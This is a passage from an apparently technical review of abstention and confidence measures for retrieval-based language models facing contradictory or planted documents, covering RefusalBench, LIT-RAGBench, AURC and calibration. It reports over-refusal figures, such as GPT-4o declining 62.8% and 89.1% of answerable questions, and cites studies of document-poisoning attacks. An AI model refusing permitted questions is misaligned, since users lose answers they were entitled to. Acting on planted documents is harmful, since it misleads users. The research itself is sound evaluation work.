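It is also debatable whether answering in the misleading condition is an error. The prompts told the models to use only the provided passages, and the planted document contains enough information to answer the question, so a model that repeats it has followed its instructions. The 41.6% is better read as the share of cases in which these models relied on a single plausible source instead of abstaining.

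### Detecting a defect and naming it

Muhamed and colleagues include contradictions as one of six kinds of defect in *RefusalBench*. The other five are ambiguity, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail (such as documents that give two salaries when the question asks for a city's average income), and requests for opinions or predictions that the facts cannot support. They started with questions that leading models could answer, then had language models introduce a defect into the question or its documents by following one of 176 written instructions.

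Damage in each category has three levels of intensity. Low-intensity damage is subtle, and a competent reader should answer despite it, so abstaining is needless. Medium-intensity damage creates a clear defect, and high-intensity damage creates a severe one, often a logical paradox. The reader should abstain at both of these levels.

Four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Nova Pro) wrote the damaged versions, and a case entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. The benchmark has 1,600 cases with a single Wikipedia passage and 1,506 with ten passages from the web. A human expert checked 30 contradiction cases from each set and passed 96.7% of the single-passage cases and 93.3% of the ten-passage cases.

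The researchers tested over 30 models and variants from 2025 and earlier, and ran nine of them, all leading commercial or open models, on both sets. Each model had to either answer or reply with a code for the type of defect. This separates the skill of detecting a defect, which requires only an abstention, from that of identifying its type, which requires the right code.

On the single-passage set, Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for abstention, the lowest rate of the nine models. But it gave the right defect code for only 54.1% of the cases it caught, and it abstained on 62.8% of the cases it should have answered. o4-mini missed more cases (21.5%) but abstained needlessly less often (17.8%). Yet the two models correctly named almost the same share of all defects, 51.8% for GPT-4o and 52.0% for o4-mini.

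GPT-4o's 62.8% comes from a benchmark in which every case has some damage, so it does not mean that the model would decline most ordinary questions. The leading models had all answered the undamaged versions correctly. The figure is still striking because GPT-4o was one of the four models that had approved these cases as answerable, though it could see the original answer when it checked them.

Naming the defect is useful because a person learns more from "these documents contradict each other" than from "the answer is missing". It is also some evidence that the reader noticed the intended problem rather than abstaining out of general caution. But the categories overlap. The prompt gives an order of precedence for cases that fit several codes, with contradiction fourth, after false premise, ambiguity and level of detail. A reader can therefore lose the point for a reasonable abstention under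 a neighbouring code.

Models that missed fewer abstentions tended to make more needless ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates on the single-passage set. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that models have to choose between too much caution and too little. But the trade-off is not fixed, since Claude 4 Sonnet made fewer errors of both kinds (10.9% missed and 32.2% needless abstentions) than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.6% and 42.3%). Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning raised the share of defects it named correctly by less than one percentage point.

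### The Calibrated Refusal Score

To summarise both sides in one number, Muhamed and colleagues use the Calibrated Refusal Score:

Calibrated Refusal Score = (answer accuracy + refusal accuracy) / 2

Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the reader answers correctly. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains and names the right defect. On the single-passage set, Claude 4 Sonnet had the top score, 65.3%, with an answer accuracy of 57.7% and a refusal accuracy of 73.0%. GPT-4o came last with 42.5%. Despite its name, the score does not measure calibration in the usual sense, because it does not use the reader's confidence.

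The score avoids two weaknesses of F1 by counting wrong answers as failures and giving answerable and unanswerable questions equal weight, however many there are of each. The difference is large on the ten-passage set, where 1,056 of the 1,506 cases (70%) call for abstention. Always abstaining would earn an F1 of 0.82 there, and the published error rates imply that none of the nine models does better. GPT-4o comes closest at 0.81, even though it declined 89.1% of the questions it should have answered.

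The Calibrated Refusal Score reverses the ranking. GPT-4o again comes last, with 25.2%, and Claude 4 Sonnet comes first, with 51.7%, although Claude's F1 is only about 0.65. This set uses a measure of whether the relevant passages support the whole answer in place of answer accuracy. A reader that gave the same refusal code for every question would score at most 17%.

The score treats an abstention under the wrong code the same as a confident answer to an unanswerable question, even though the confident answer is usually much worse for someone who might act on the response.

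### Contradictions in one passage and in ten

The results for contradictions alone, at the medium and high intensities that call for abstention, differ sharply between the two sets. These are averages over the nine leading models:

| What the reader did | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained and named the contradiction | 82.7% | 42.2% |
| Abstained but gave another reason | 5.0% | 13.6% |
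| Answered anyway | 12.3% | 44.2% |

In the single-passage set, both conflicting statements are in the same document, so the 82.7% is weak evidence of how models handle disagreement between sources. In the ten-passage set, which is closer to what a search system returns, the models answered nearly half of the contradictory cases as if there were no contradiction. Most of their failures were therefore missed abstentions rather than wrong codes.

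The number of passages may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets also use different questions and the ten-passage set asks for longer answers. Still, Muhamed and colleagues observed that irrelevant passages can distract a reader from the relevant ones, which would make a contradiction easier to overlook.

Individual models varied widely on the ten-passage set. The last column covers all six categories because the researchers do not report needless abstentions separately for contradictions.

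| Model | Contradictions named, one passage | Contradictions named, ten passages | Needless abstentions, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 68.6% | 53.6% |
| Nova Pro | 85.2% | 64.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 49.4% | 41.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 83.8% | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 36.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 32.2% | 89.1% |
| o4-mini | 71.9% | 31.0% | 32.9% |
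| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.5% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| Nova Premier | 76.4% | 23.4% | 20.7% |

The two models that named the most contradictions among ten passages also abstained needlessly on more than half of the answerable questions. The two that named the fewest had the lowest rates of needless abstention. Some of the ranking on contradictions therefore reflects how readily a model abstains in general. Claude 4 Sonnet is the clearest example, tying for first place with one passage but coming second to last with ten. GPT-4o is the exception because it abstained on nearly everything but seldom gave contradiction as the reason.

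For these models, overlooking real contradictions was a much bigger problem than raising false alarms about them. In the 450 answerable cases with ten passages, they gave the contradiction code only 3.3% of the time on average, or in about 15 cases. Even if all 15 came from the 101 cases with a mild, resolvable contradiction, the models would have wrongly treated only 15% of those as unresolvable. The most common reason they gave for needless abstention was missing information, which they cited in 21.8% of the answerable cases.

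### Three contradictions in LIT-RAGBench

*LIT-RAGBench*, from March 2026, tests some slightly newer models on 114 Japanese questions, each with an English translation. The questions concern invented companies and products, so a model cannot answer from memory. Of the 114, 54 are answerable, and another 54 are the same questions without the relevant documents. Three more have incomplete documents, and only three have documents that contradict each other.

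Claude Sonnet 4 handled all the contradictions correctly, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. This is weak evidence because there were only three questions, and the English versions are translations of them. A model that noticed only half of all contradictions would still catch all three one time in eight. The prompt told the models to say they could not answer when evidence was lacking, but it gave no instruction about contradictions, so some of the failures may reflect uncertainty about what counted as a correct response.

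The results on needless abstention are more informative and come from 54 answerable questions per language. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 8 of them in Japanese (14.8%) and 20 in English (37.0%). Its average of 25.9% was the highest of the 15 models. GPT-5 averaged 6.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest average, 2.8%.

On the 60 English questions that call for abstention, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly abstained on 58 and GPT-5 on 56, so Claude ranks first on recall, 0.97 to 0.93. But Claude also made 15 more needless abstentions than GPT-5, which gave it lower precision (0.74 against 0.92) and a lower F1 (0.84 against 0.93).

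## Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of questions answered, as the confidence required to answer varies. It can show how GPT-5 would do on *LIT-RAGBench* if it abstained as often as Claude Sonnet 4, which counts of missed and needless abstentions can't show because they describe a model at only one level of caution.

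### From pattern recognition to neural networks

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chi-Keung Chow gave an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's approach needs an explicit penalty for each rejection. Franc, Prusa and Voracek point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that this penalty is hard to set in some applications. They also analyse the alternative of fixing the highest acceptable risk and answering as many cases as possible within it.

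El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its current name and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a system can achieve. A system that rejects everything has zero risk, so a risk figure means little without the coverage. Their method avoids errors by answering only when every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. They showed that guaranteeing zero errors can force even a simple linear classifier to reject everything.

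Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They ranked a trained network's answers by confidence and searched for a threshold that kept the risk below a chosen limit. On the ImageNet photo collection, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the cases. This result counted an answer as an error only if the right label was not among the network's five best guesses. When they counted only the first guess and answered 60% of the cases, the error rate was 10% with one measure of confidence and more than 20% with another.

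### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose a reader answers ten questions and attaches a different confidence to each answer. Sorted from most to least confident, the answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. A threshold is the lowest confidence at which the system still gives the answer. Lowering it past one answer at a time produces the curve:

| Least confident answer given | Result | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
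|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2nd | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3rd | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4th | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5th | right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6th | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7th | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8th | right | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9th | wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 10th | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40.0% |

Some researchers plot accuracy instead of risk. This accuracy-coverage curve is the same curve upside down, so at 60% coverage it would show 83.3%.

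Coverage at a fixed risk is the largest coverage at which selective risk stays within a limit. For a limit of 20%, this coverage is 60%. Selective risk also exceeds the limit earlier, at 40% coverage, so a rule that stopped at the first breach would report only 30%.

Coverage at a fixed error limit can change far more than the rest of the curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two confidence scores for the small model Qwen-7B on multiple-choice science questions: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the model's own check of its answer. Switching from the first to the second reduced the error at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%, but raised coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3%. A few errors among the most confident answers can keep the curve above a strict limit almost from the start, so giving those errors lower confidence can make a system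 that looked useless look practical.

To summarise the whole curve, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, used the area under it, or AURC:

AURC = (1/n) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(n)]

Here n is the number of answers and R(k) is the selective risk among the k most confident. The ten risks in the table average 0.189, which is the area under the curve. Lower is better, but even a perfect ordering has an area above zero when some answers are wrong. If the four errors here were ranked last, the area would be 0.113. Geifman and colleagues call the difference between the actual area and this minimum the excess AURC, which is 0.076 here.

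A random ordering has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, here 0.4. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use this to rescale the excess AURC so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. The ten answers score 0.076/(0.4 − 0.113), or 0.26.

### Accuracy and ordering in one number

A reader can lower its AURC by getting more answers right or by ranking its errors lower. An AURC of 0.189 does not separate these two effects. Measures of ordering alone have a worse problem, because they can improve when the reader gets worse.

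Suppose the eighth answer in the example had also been wrong. The reader now makes five errors instead of four, and AURC correctly worsens from 0.189 to 0.222. But excess AURC improves from 0.076 to 0.045, because nearly all the errors are now at the bottom of the ranking. AUROC, another common measure of ordering, also improves, from 0.83 to 0.92. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

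Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed the same effect with an image classifier that was right 95.3% of the time. They took its 10,000 answers and made the 300 least confident correct ones wrong. AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%, while AURC worsened by 38%. They conclude that AURC is the better measure for comparing systems that give different answers, as two readers almost always do. Excess AURC is more useful for comparing confidence scores for the same answers, where accuracy can't change.

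### The weight of confident errors

An error in first place raises all ten of the selective risks that AURC averages, especially those calculated over few answers. It adds (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.293, to the area. An error in last place adds only 0.010.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is excessive. They propose dividing the number of errors at each threshold by the total number of questions, including those the system leaves unanswered. The average of these "generalised risks" is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. An error in first place adds 0.10, and the amount falls by 0.01 with each place, to 0.01 for an error in last place. For the ten answers, AUGRC is 0.14.

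On a large test, AUGRC separates neatly into ordering and accuracy. If a is the share of right answers, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

The second term depends only on accuracy and is the lowest possible value, reached when the ordering is perfect. The formula gives 0.12 for the example instead of 0.14 because it treats the curve as continuous, but the example has only ten answers.

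AURC and AUGRC can rank two readers differently. Suppose readers A and B each give ten answers. A gets only its most and least confident answers wrong, while B gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident wrong. A makes fewer errors and has the better AUROC (0.50 against 0.43) and AUGRC (0.11 against 0.18), but B has the better AURC (0.259 against 0.303). Traub and colleagues consider this kind of reversal a flaw. But a system that gave only its three most confident answers would make no errors with B and one with A, so ranking by AURC makes sense if the system will answer few questions. If the designers already know roughly what coverage they need, the risk at that coverage is more informative than either area.

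Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores for image classifiers and found that switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three ranked highest on five of six datasets. Four very confident errors, out of 446, produced the main peaks in the first quarter of one classifier's curve, which raised its AURC. The images behind such errors were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

Mislabelled questions may do even more damage in tests with contradictory documents, where annotators can disagree about which source is right. If a reader confidently rejects a bad source that the annotators trusted, its response counts as an error and raises AURC more than almost any other response would. Checking the most confident errors by hand is therefore worth the small effort.

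### Small tests and estimated areas

AURC depends slightly on the number of test questions. If 40% of answers are wrong and all of them rank below the correct ones in confidence, AURC is 0.113 for ten questions, 0.095 for a hundred and 0.094 for an unlimited number. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the population value that a finite test estimates in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. With unlimited data, each error has a weight of −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile. Small samples tend to give too little weight to errors near the top and slightly too much to lower-ranked ones.

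Zhou and colleagues compared several estimators:

- The usual average of selective risks. It gives the answer ranked r-th from the bottom a weight of 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1), and yields 0.189 for the ten answers.
- A version with the weight −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)). It always gives a lower area when there are errors, 0.176 in the example.
- SELE, a simpler lower bound from Franc and colleagues, and twice SELE.

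On samples of 8 to 1,024 items from image collections and product reviews, the first two estimators approached the true area as the samples grew. SELE stayed too low, and doubling it usually made it too high. The error of the first two shrinks at a rate of √(ln n / n), where n is the number of questions, so quadrupling n cuts the error by a little under half. With several hundred questions, the two give nearly the same result, and the choice between them matters less than which questions are in the test.

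Differences in how the area is calculated can matter more. Joining the ten points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them gives 0.169, which leaves out the area below 10% coverage, where the curve starts. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the area by the width of the coverage range, which would give 0.187 here.

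A published AURC can even be too low to be possible. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested systems in which a language model splits a scientific claim into conditions and a separate model checks each condition against the evidence. With GPT-5.2, the system was right on 39.5% of claims in the SciFact dataset and had a reported AURC of 0.226. At that accuracy, ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would give an AURC of about 0.238, so 0.226 can't be the average risk over all coverage levels. The paper also joined points with straight lines, which can fall below the true curve when there are few points.

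A small sample also weakens any guarantee about risk. At 60% coverage, the example has one error in six answers, or 16.7%. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, the true risk could be as high as 58% at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below 20% at the same confidence level would require at least 14 answers with no errors. Choosing the best threshold on the same questions weakens the evidence further.

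Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this search by requiring stronger evidence at each threshold they try. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they aimed for a risk of at most 2% and measured 1.5% on new images, at 85% coverage. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to confidence that models state as a number. Such guarantees hold only if later questions resemble those used to set the threshold.

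### Readers that don't produce a full ranking

A reader that either answers or says "I don't know", without giving its confidence, produces a single point instead of a curve. Suppose one reader has 60% coverage and 16.7% risk, and another has 80% coverage and 25% risk. Both points lie on the curve in the table, so they could come from the same reader at two thresholds. The two points therefore don't show which reader is better at recognising its own errors.

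The usual remedy is to ask the reader for a best answer and a confidence score on every question, then apply the threshold afterwards, as Joren and colleagues did. Otherwise the curve has to stop at the reader's own coverage, because there are no further answers to grade. Stopping early makes the reader look better. In the example, the area is 0.103 instead of 0.189 when averaged over only the first six answers.

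A reader asked to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 can give only 101 different values, so on a test with more than 101 questions, some answers must tie in confidence. Many AURC formulas, including the one in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), assume there are no ties.

Suppose the reader had stated 90% for its first seven answers and 60% for the last three. Only two thresholds now make a difference, with coverage of 70% and 100%. The AURC is 0.144 if a program puts the right answers first within each tied group, and 0.541 if it puts the wrong ones first. A program that keeps tied answers in the order of the data file can produce anything in this range, depending on how the file is sorted. Breaking ties at random many times gives an average of 0.310. Assigning every tied answer the selective risk of its whole group gives 0.320 and involves no chance.

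*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) repeats an earlier study, breaking ties at random 50 times. The earlier study reported the same AURC, 0.311, for a yes-or-no signal and for a more detailed count. Both signals placed the same 221 of 300 answers first, but only the count ranked the other 79. Curves covering all 300 answers would generally have differed, so the matching figures suggest that the earlier calculation stopped at 73.7% coverage. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) instead uses a second score to break ties between answers with the same number of votes, so its result describes the two scores together.

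### When abstaining or giving both sides is correct

A standard risk-coverage curve assumes that every question has a right answer and that abstaining only withholds that answer. When the retrieved documents contradict each other, however, "I cannot tell from these documents" may itself be the correct response. Researchers have handled this case in different ways.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Risk of Web Question Answering*, count only wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions as errors. They never count an abstention as an error, even on an answerable question, and they leave abstentions out of the confidence ranking. This fits their concern with misleading search engine users, but it means the risk figure is the same whether an abstention is justified or needless. Setiawan ranks every response, including abstentions, and counts an abstention as correct wherever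 the test calls for one. The AURC in that study therefore measures whether confidence predicts correct behaviour, which includes correct abstentions as well as correct answers.

When abstentions enter the ranking, their position matters. Suppose the documents can't settle the last two of the ten questions, and the reader abstains on both instead of answering wrongly. The same behaviour produces very different areas:

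| Treatment of the two abstentions | AURC |
|---|---|
| Left out, leaving eight answers | 0.144 |
| Counted as right, with zero confidence | 0.157 |
| Counted as right, with the highest confidence | 0.086 |
| Counted as wrong, with zero confidence | 0.189 |

Giving zero confidence to a response that contains no answer places correct abstentions at the bottom of the ranking, where they help least. In this example, including them gives a worse area than leaving them out. In the last row, the reader gets the same score as if it had given two wrong answers.

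A better approach is to rank responses by the reader's confidence that the response itself is correct. Suppose an archive dates the treaty to 1918, a history book dates it to 1919, and the rule is that the reader should report both dates. A response that gives both and says the sources disagree has a loss of 0, and one that gives a single date as fact has a loss of 1. The reader may think each date is only 50% likely and still be 95% sure that the sources disagree, so its response with both dates should be ranked at 95%. If the rule calls for abstention instead, a response saying that the documents don't settle the date has a loss of 0, and it is also ranked by the reader's confidence that it is correct.

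Ding and colleagues point out that AURC also works with graded losses, so a test could assign a loss of 0.5 to a response that mentions both dates but presents one as settled. Traub and colleagues warn that graded losses may worsen the overweighting of confident errors.

This approach separates judging the documents from deciding whether to withhold a response. Abdaljalil and colleagues do the same with SciFact claims, for which "not enough information" is one of the possible verdicts and can be right or wrong. The system uses a confidence threshold to decide whether to withhold its verdict, even when that verdict is "not enough information."

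Their confidence score also responds to contradictions. For each condition, it takes the difference between the strongest supporting and strongest opposing evidence, so equally strong evidence on both sides gives a score near zero. But the system uses the largest difference among the essential conditions, so confidence can be high when the evidence is clear on one condition but contradictory on another.

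On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts, this confidence score worked poorly at high coverage. With GPT-5.2, 65.0% of all answers were wrong, and after the least confident fifth were withheld, 65.6% of the rest were wrong. With GPT-4o mini, the error rate rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. It rose for all six models, even though every reported AURC was below the model's overall error rate, which suggested a better-than-random ordering. AURC alone would not have shown that a modest amount of abstention failed to reduce the error rate.

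### Separate curves for contradictory and consistent documents

A single curve for all questions can make a reader seem much better at judging contradictions than it is. Suppose a test has 50 questions with consistent documents and 50 with contradictory ones, and the correct response is always a single answer. On the consistent half, the reader's confidence is always 90% and it gets 45 right. On the contradictory half, its confidence is always 60% and it gets 25 right.

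The curve for all 100 questions looks good because the confidence scores separate the two halves, but within each half they contain no information about which answers are right. Over the full set, risk is 10% at 50% coverage and 30% at full coverage. With ties broken at random, the AURC is about 0.16, roughly half that of a random ordering. Computed separately, the areas for the two halves are 0.10 and 0.50, the same as for random orderings. The scores therefore reflect whether the documents disagree, but not whether the reader resolved the disagreement correctly.

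The combined curve also depends on the mix of questions. This reader's coverage at 10% risk equals the share of questions with consistent documents. That share is 50% on this test, but it would be 75% at the conflict rate Liu and colleagues found in web results, so coverage would rise with no change in the reader's ability.

Even with separate curves, both groups should have the same threshold unless the system can reliably detect contradictions, because otherwise it can't apply a different threshold to each group in use. At a threshold of 80%, the reader in this example answers every consistent question and no contradictory ones. At 50%, it answers everything, and half of its answers to the contradictory questions are wrong, though the overall risk is only 30%.

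## Whether confidence falls when documents disagree

The reader in the last example was 90% confident when its documents agreed and 60% confident when they contradicted each other. In published tests, most readers' confidence falls by only a few points, stays level or even rises, while their accuracy drops much further.

### Three measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. A program sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. ECE averages these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

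ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Zero is perfect. Too much and too little confidence count the same.

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. AUROC, the measure of ordering from the previous section, is 0.5 when confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and below 0.5 when wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

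A score for all questions together can hide a failure to respond to contradictions. Suppose half of a test's questions have consistent documents and half have contradictory ones. A reader gets 95% of the first half right and 65% of the second, but its confidence is always 80%. Its overall accuracy is also 80%, so its pooled ECE is zero. Within each half the error is 0.15, because the reader is underconfident on consistent documents and overconfident on contradictory ones, and the two faults cancel. Here is the same reader beside one that gives the same answers with 95% and 65% confidence:

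| Measure | Always 80% confident | 95% or 65% confident |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all questions | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, consistent documents | 0.15 | 0 |
| ECE, contradictory documents | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.160 | 0.138 |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Pooled ECE cannot distinguish the two readers. The Brier score and AUROC can, but only separate figures for each half show where the first reader goes wrong.

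### Where confidence comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as responses get longer, and if an answer can be worded in several ways, its probability is split among them. For yes/no questions, researchers can avoid both problems by comparing only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

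A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when a company does not reveal token probabilities. A third is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the answers match. Semantic entropy, a version of this method, first groups the answers by meaning so that different wordings of one answer count as agreement.

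Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, compared ways of measuring confidence on PaLM, a 2022 Google model, without retrieved documents. One method drew ten samples per question and used the share that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. On unambiguous questions, this did about as well as token probability (AUROC 0.830 against 0.843). On AmbigQA, where about half the questions are ambiguous, it did much better (0.821 against 0.731). It also let the system answer 26.2% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for token probability.

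When a question is ambiguous, a model's sampled answers can differ even though each is valid. "Where is the World Cup going to be?" may call for a country or for a list of host cities. If a model finds the two readings equally likely and knows both answers, about half its samples will name the country and half the cities. The 50% agreement then reflects uncertainty about what the question means rather than about the facts. The same can happen when retrieved documents give complementary answers, such as the two meanings of "CI" in CONFLICTS. Abstaining because of low agreement would withhold an answer that the model could have given in full.

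### Why samples can agree on a planted answer

Agreement between samples measures how concentrated the model's answers are, so it can be high when a planted document makes a false answer very likely. The document influences every sample because they all start from the same prompt. If it raises the probability of the false answer to 95%, ten independent samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time.

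Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found that Llama-3.1-8B became more confident when some of its documents were planted to mislead it. They gave the model five Wikipedia passages per question, then replaced two with documents supporting a false answer. Its ten sampled answers became more similar to each other, and the average token probability rose. Each set still contained three ordinary passages, and the model stayed confident even where some of them supported the true answer.

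Combining different models does not help if they all read the same planted documents. In one test in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), where all the retrieved text was planted, three models from three companies agreed at a rate of 0.96 and were wrong 99% of the time. *TriShieldRAG* favours answering from each document separately before combining the results, which would at least expose the disagreement when only some documents are planted.

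Unanimous errors are hard to detect with semantic entropy even without retrieval. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with fifteen samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 for detecting errors on which the samples varied, but only 0.461 for errors on which all fifteen agreed.

Confidence can also fail to fall in larger models. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 open models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each question came with a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer. Adding one distracting or partly conflicting sentence lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 92.5%. Confidence, calculated from repeated samples, stayed at about 98%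 on right answers and rose from 85.4% to 88.3% on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

That rise is less certain than it looks because high-risk errors made up only 2.6% of answers before the change and 3.5% after, or about five and seven questions per model. The two averages also cover different errors, so the extra sentence may have produced new confident errors without raising the models' confidence in their old ones. Either way, a confidence threshold of 80% would have let many of these errors through.

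### Stated confidence

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. They first supplied only a passage with the right answer, then added two passages that supported wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, average confidence stayed about the same, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose and AUROC fell. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident on average.

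The researchers then trained four small models to judge each passage before answering. When passages conflict, the models should answer from memory and state the confidence they would have without any documents. Across four question sets that included such conflicts, the training lowered average ECE from about 0.41 to 0.30 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.73.

Falling back on memory when documents disagree is a questionable rule, because it ignores evidence in the documents that is often enough to resolve the contradiction, such as a newer count or an official record. Memory may also be no better calibrated, as the overconfidence of the small models in Setiawan's study suggests.

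A model's confidence can fall without helping to identify its wrong answers. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a model rated its confidence in its answers about building rules from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 95% of answers when the document collection was clean and to 75% when the collection contained planted documents. Yet ECE rose by 0.205, to 0.309, and AUROC fell by 0.161, to 0.489, so the lower ratings did not single out the wrong answers.

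### What one document should do to uncertainty

We can judge whether a confidence measure responds properly to a document only if we know which way the measure should move. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it is given retrieved text. The table lists four of them and the share of cases in which semantic entropy followed each one for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions.

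| Answer once the model has the document | What the document supports | Uncertainty should | Cases that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The answer | fall | 77% |
| Unchanged | A different answer | rise | 34% |
| Changed | The new answer, against the old | fall | 92% |
| Changed | The old answer, against the new | rise | 36% |

The fifth rule is that an irrelevant document should leave uncertainty about the same if the answer does not change.

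Uncertainty tends to fall whenever a document is present, which explains the pattern in the table. This tendency automatically satisfies the first and third rules and breaks the other two. Soudani and colleagues tested seven measures on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and none satisfied all five rules. One measure roughly counts the distinct meanings among ten sampled answers. For Mistral on PopQA, a set of factual questions, it fell from 4.18 without documents to 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. Some of that agreement might be harmless, since a model that replied every time that the irrelevant document did not help would also score low.

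Soudani and colleagues also tried a correction that raises the uncertainty score when a separate model classifies the answer as unsupported by the document. On Natural Questions, it improved semantic entropy's ranking of answers, raising AUROC from 0.675 to 0.759. But the share of cases following the second rule, which concerns an answer the model keeps despite contrary evidence, fell slightly from 34% to 33%.

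These rules assume that the retrieved text is true and consistent. If one document supports an answer and another contradicts it, uncertainty should fall under the first rule and rise under the second. The rules therefore do not settle how confidence should change when documents disagree. That change should depend on how good the evidence is on each side.

### Two contradictory pages in both orders

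Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested contradictions between documents directly. They used HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. In May 2026 they reported results for six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters under five conditions: no page, the correct page alone, the incorrect page alone, and both pages in each order. Confidence was the larger of the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", with reasoning switched off for the models that use it by default. These are averages over the six models:

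| Pages supplied | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

Confidence fell when the pages disagreed, but usually not by enough to match the fall in accuracy. The next table compares the two falls, in percentage points, when the incorrect page was added to the correct one. The last column is the share of answers that changed when the two pages swapped places.

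| Model | Correct first: confidence | Correct first: accuracy | Incorrect first: confidence | Incorrect first: accuracy | Answers that changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 21.3 | 25.1% |
| Meditron3-8B | 7.8 | 11.9 | 9.7 | 19.1 | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 26.7 | 25.2% |
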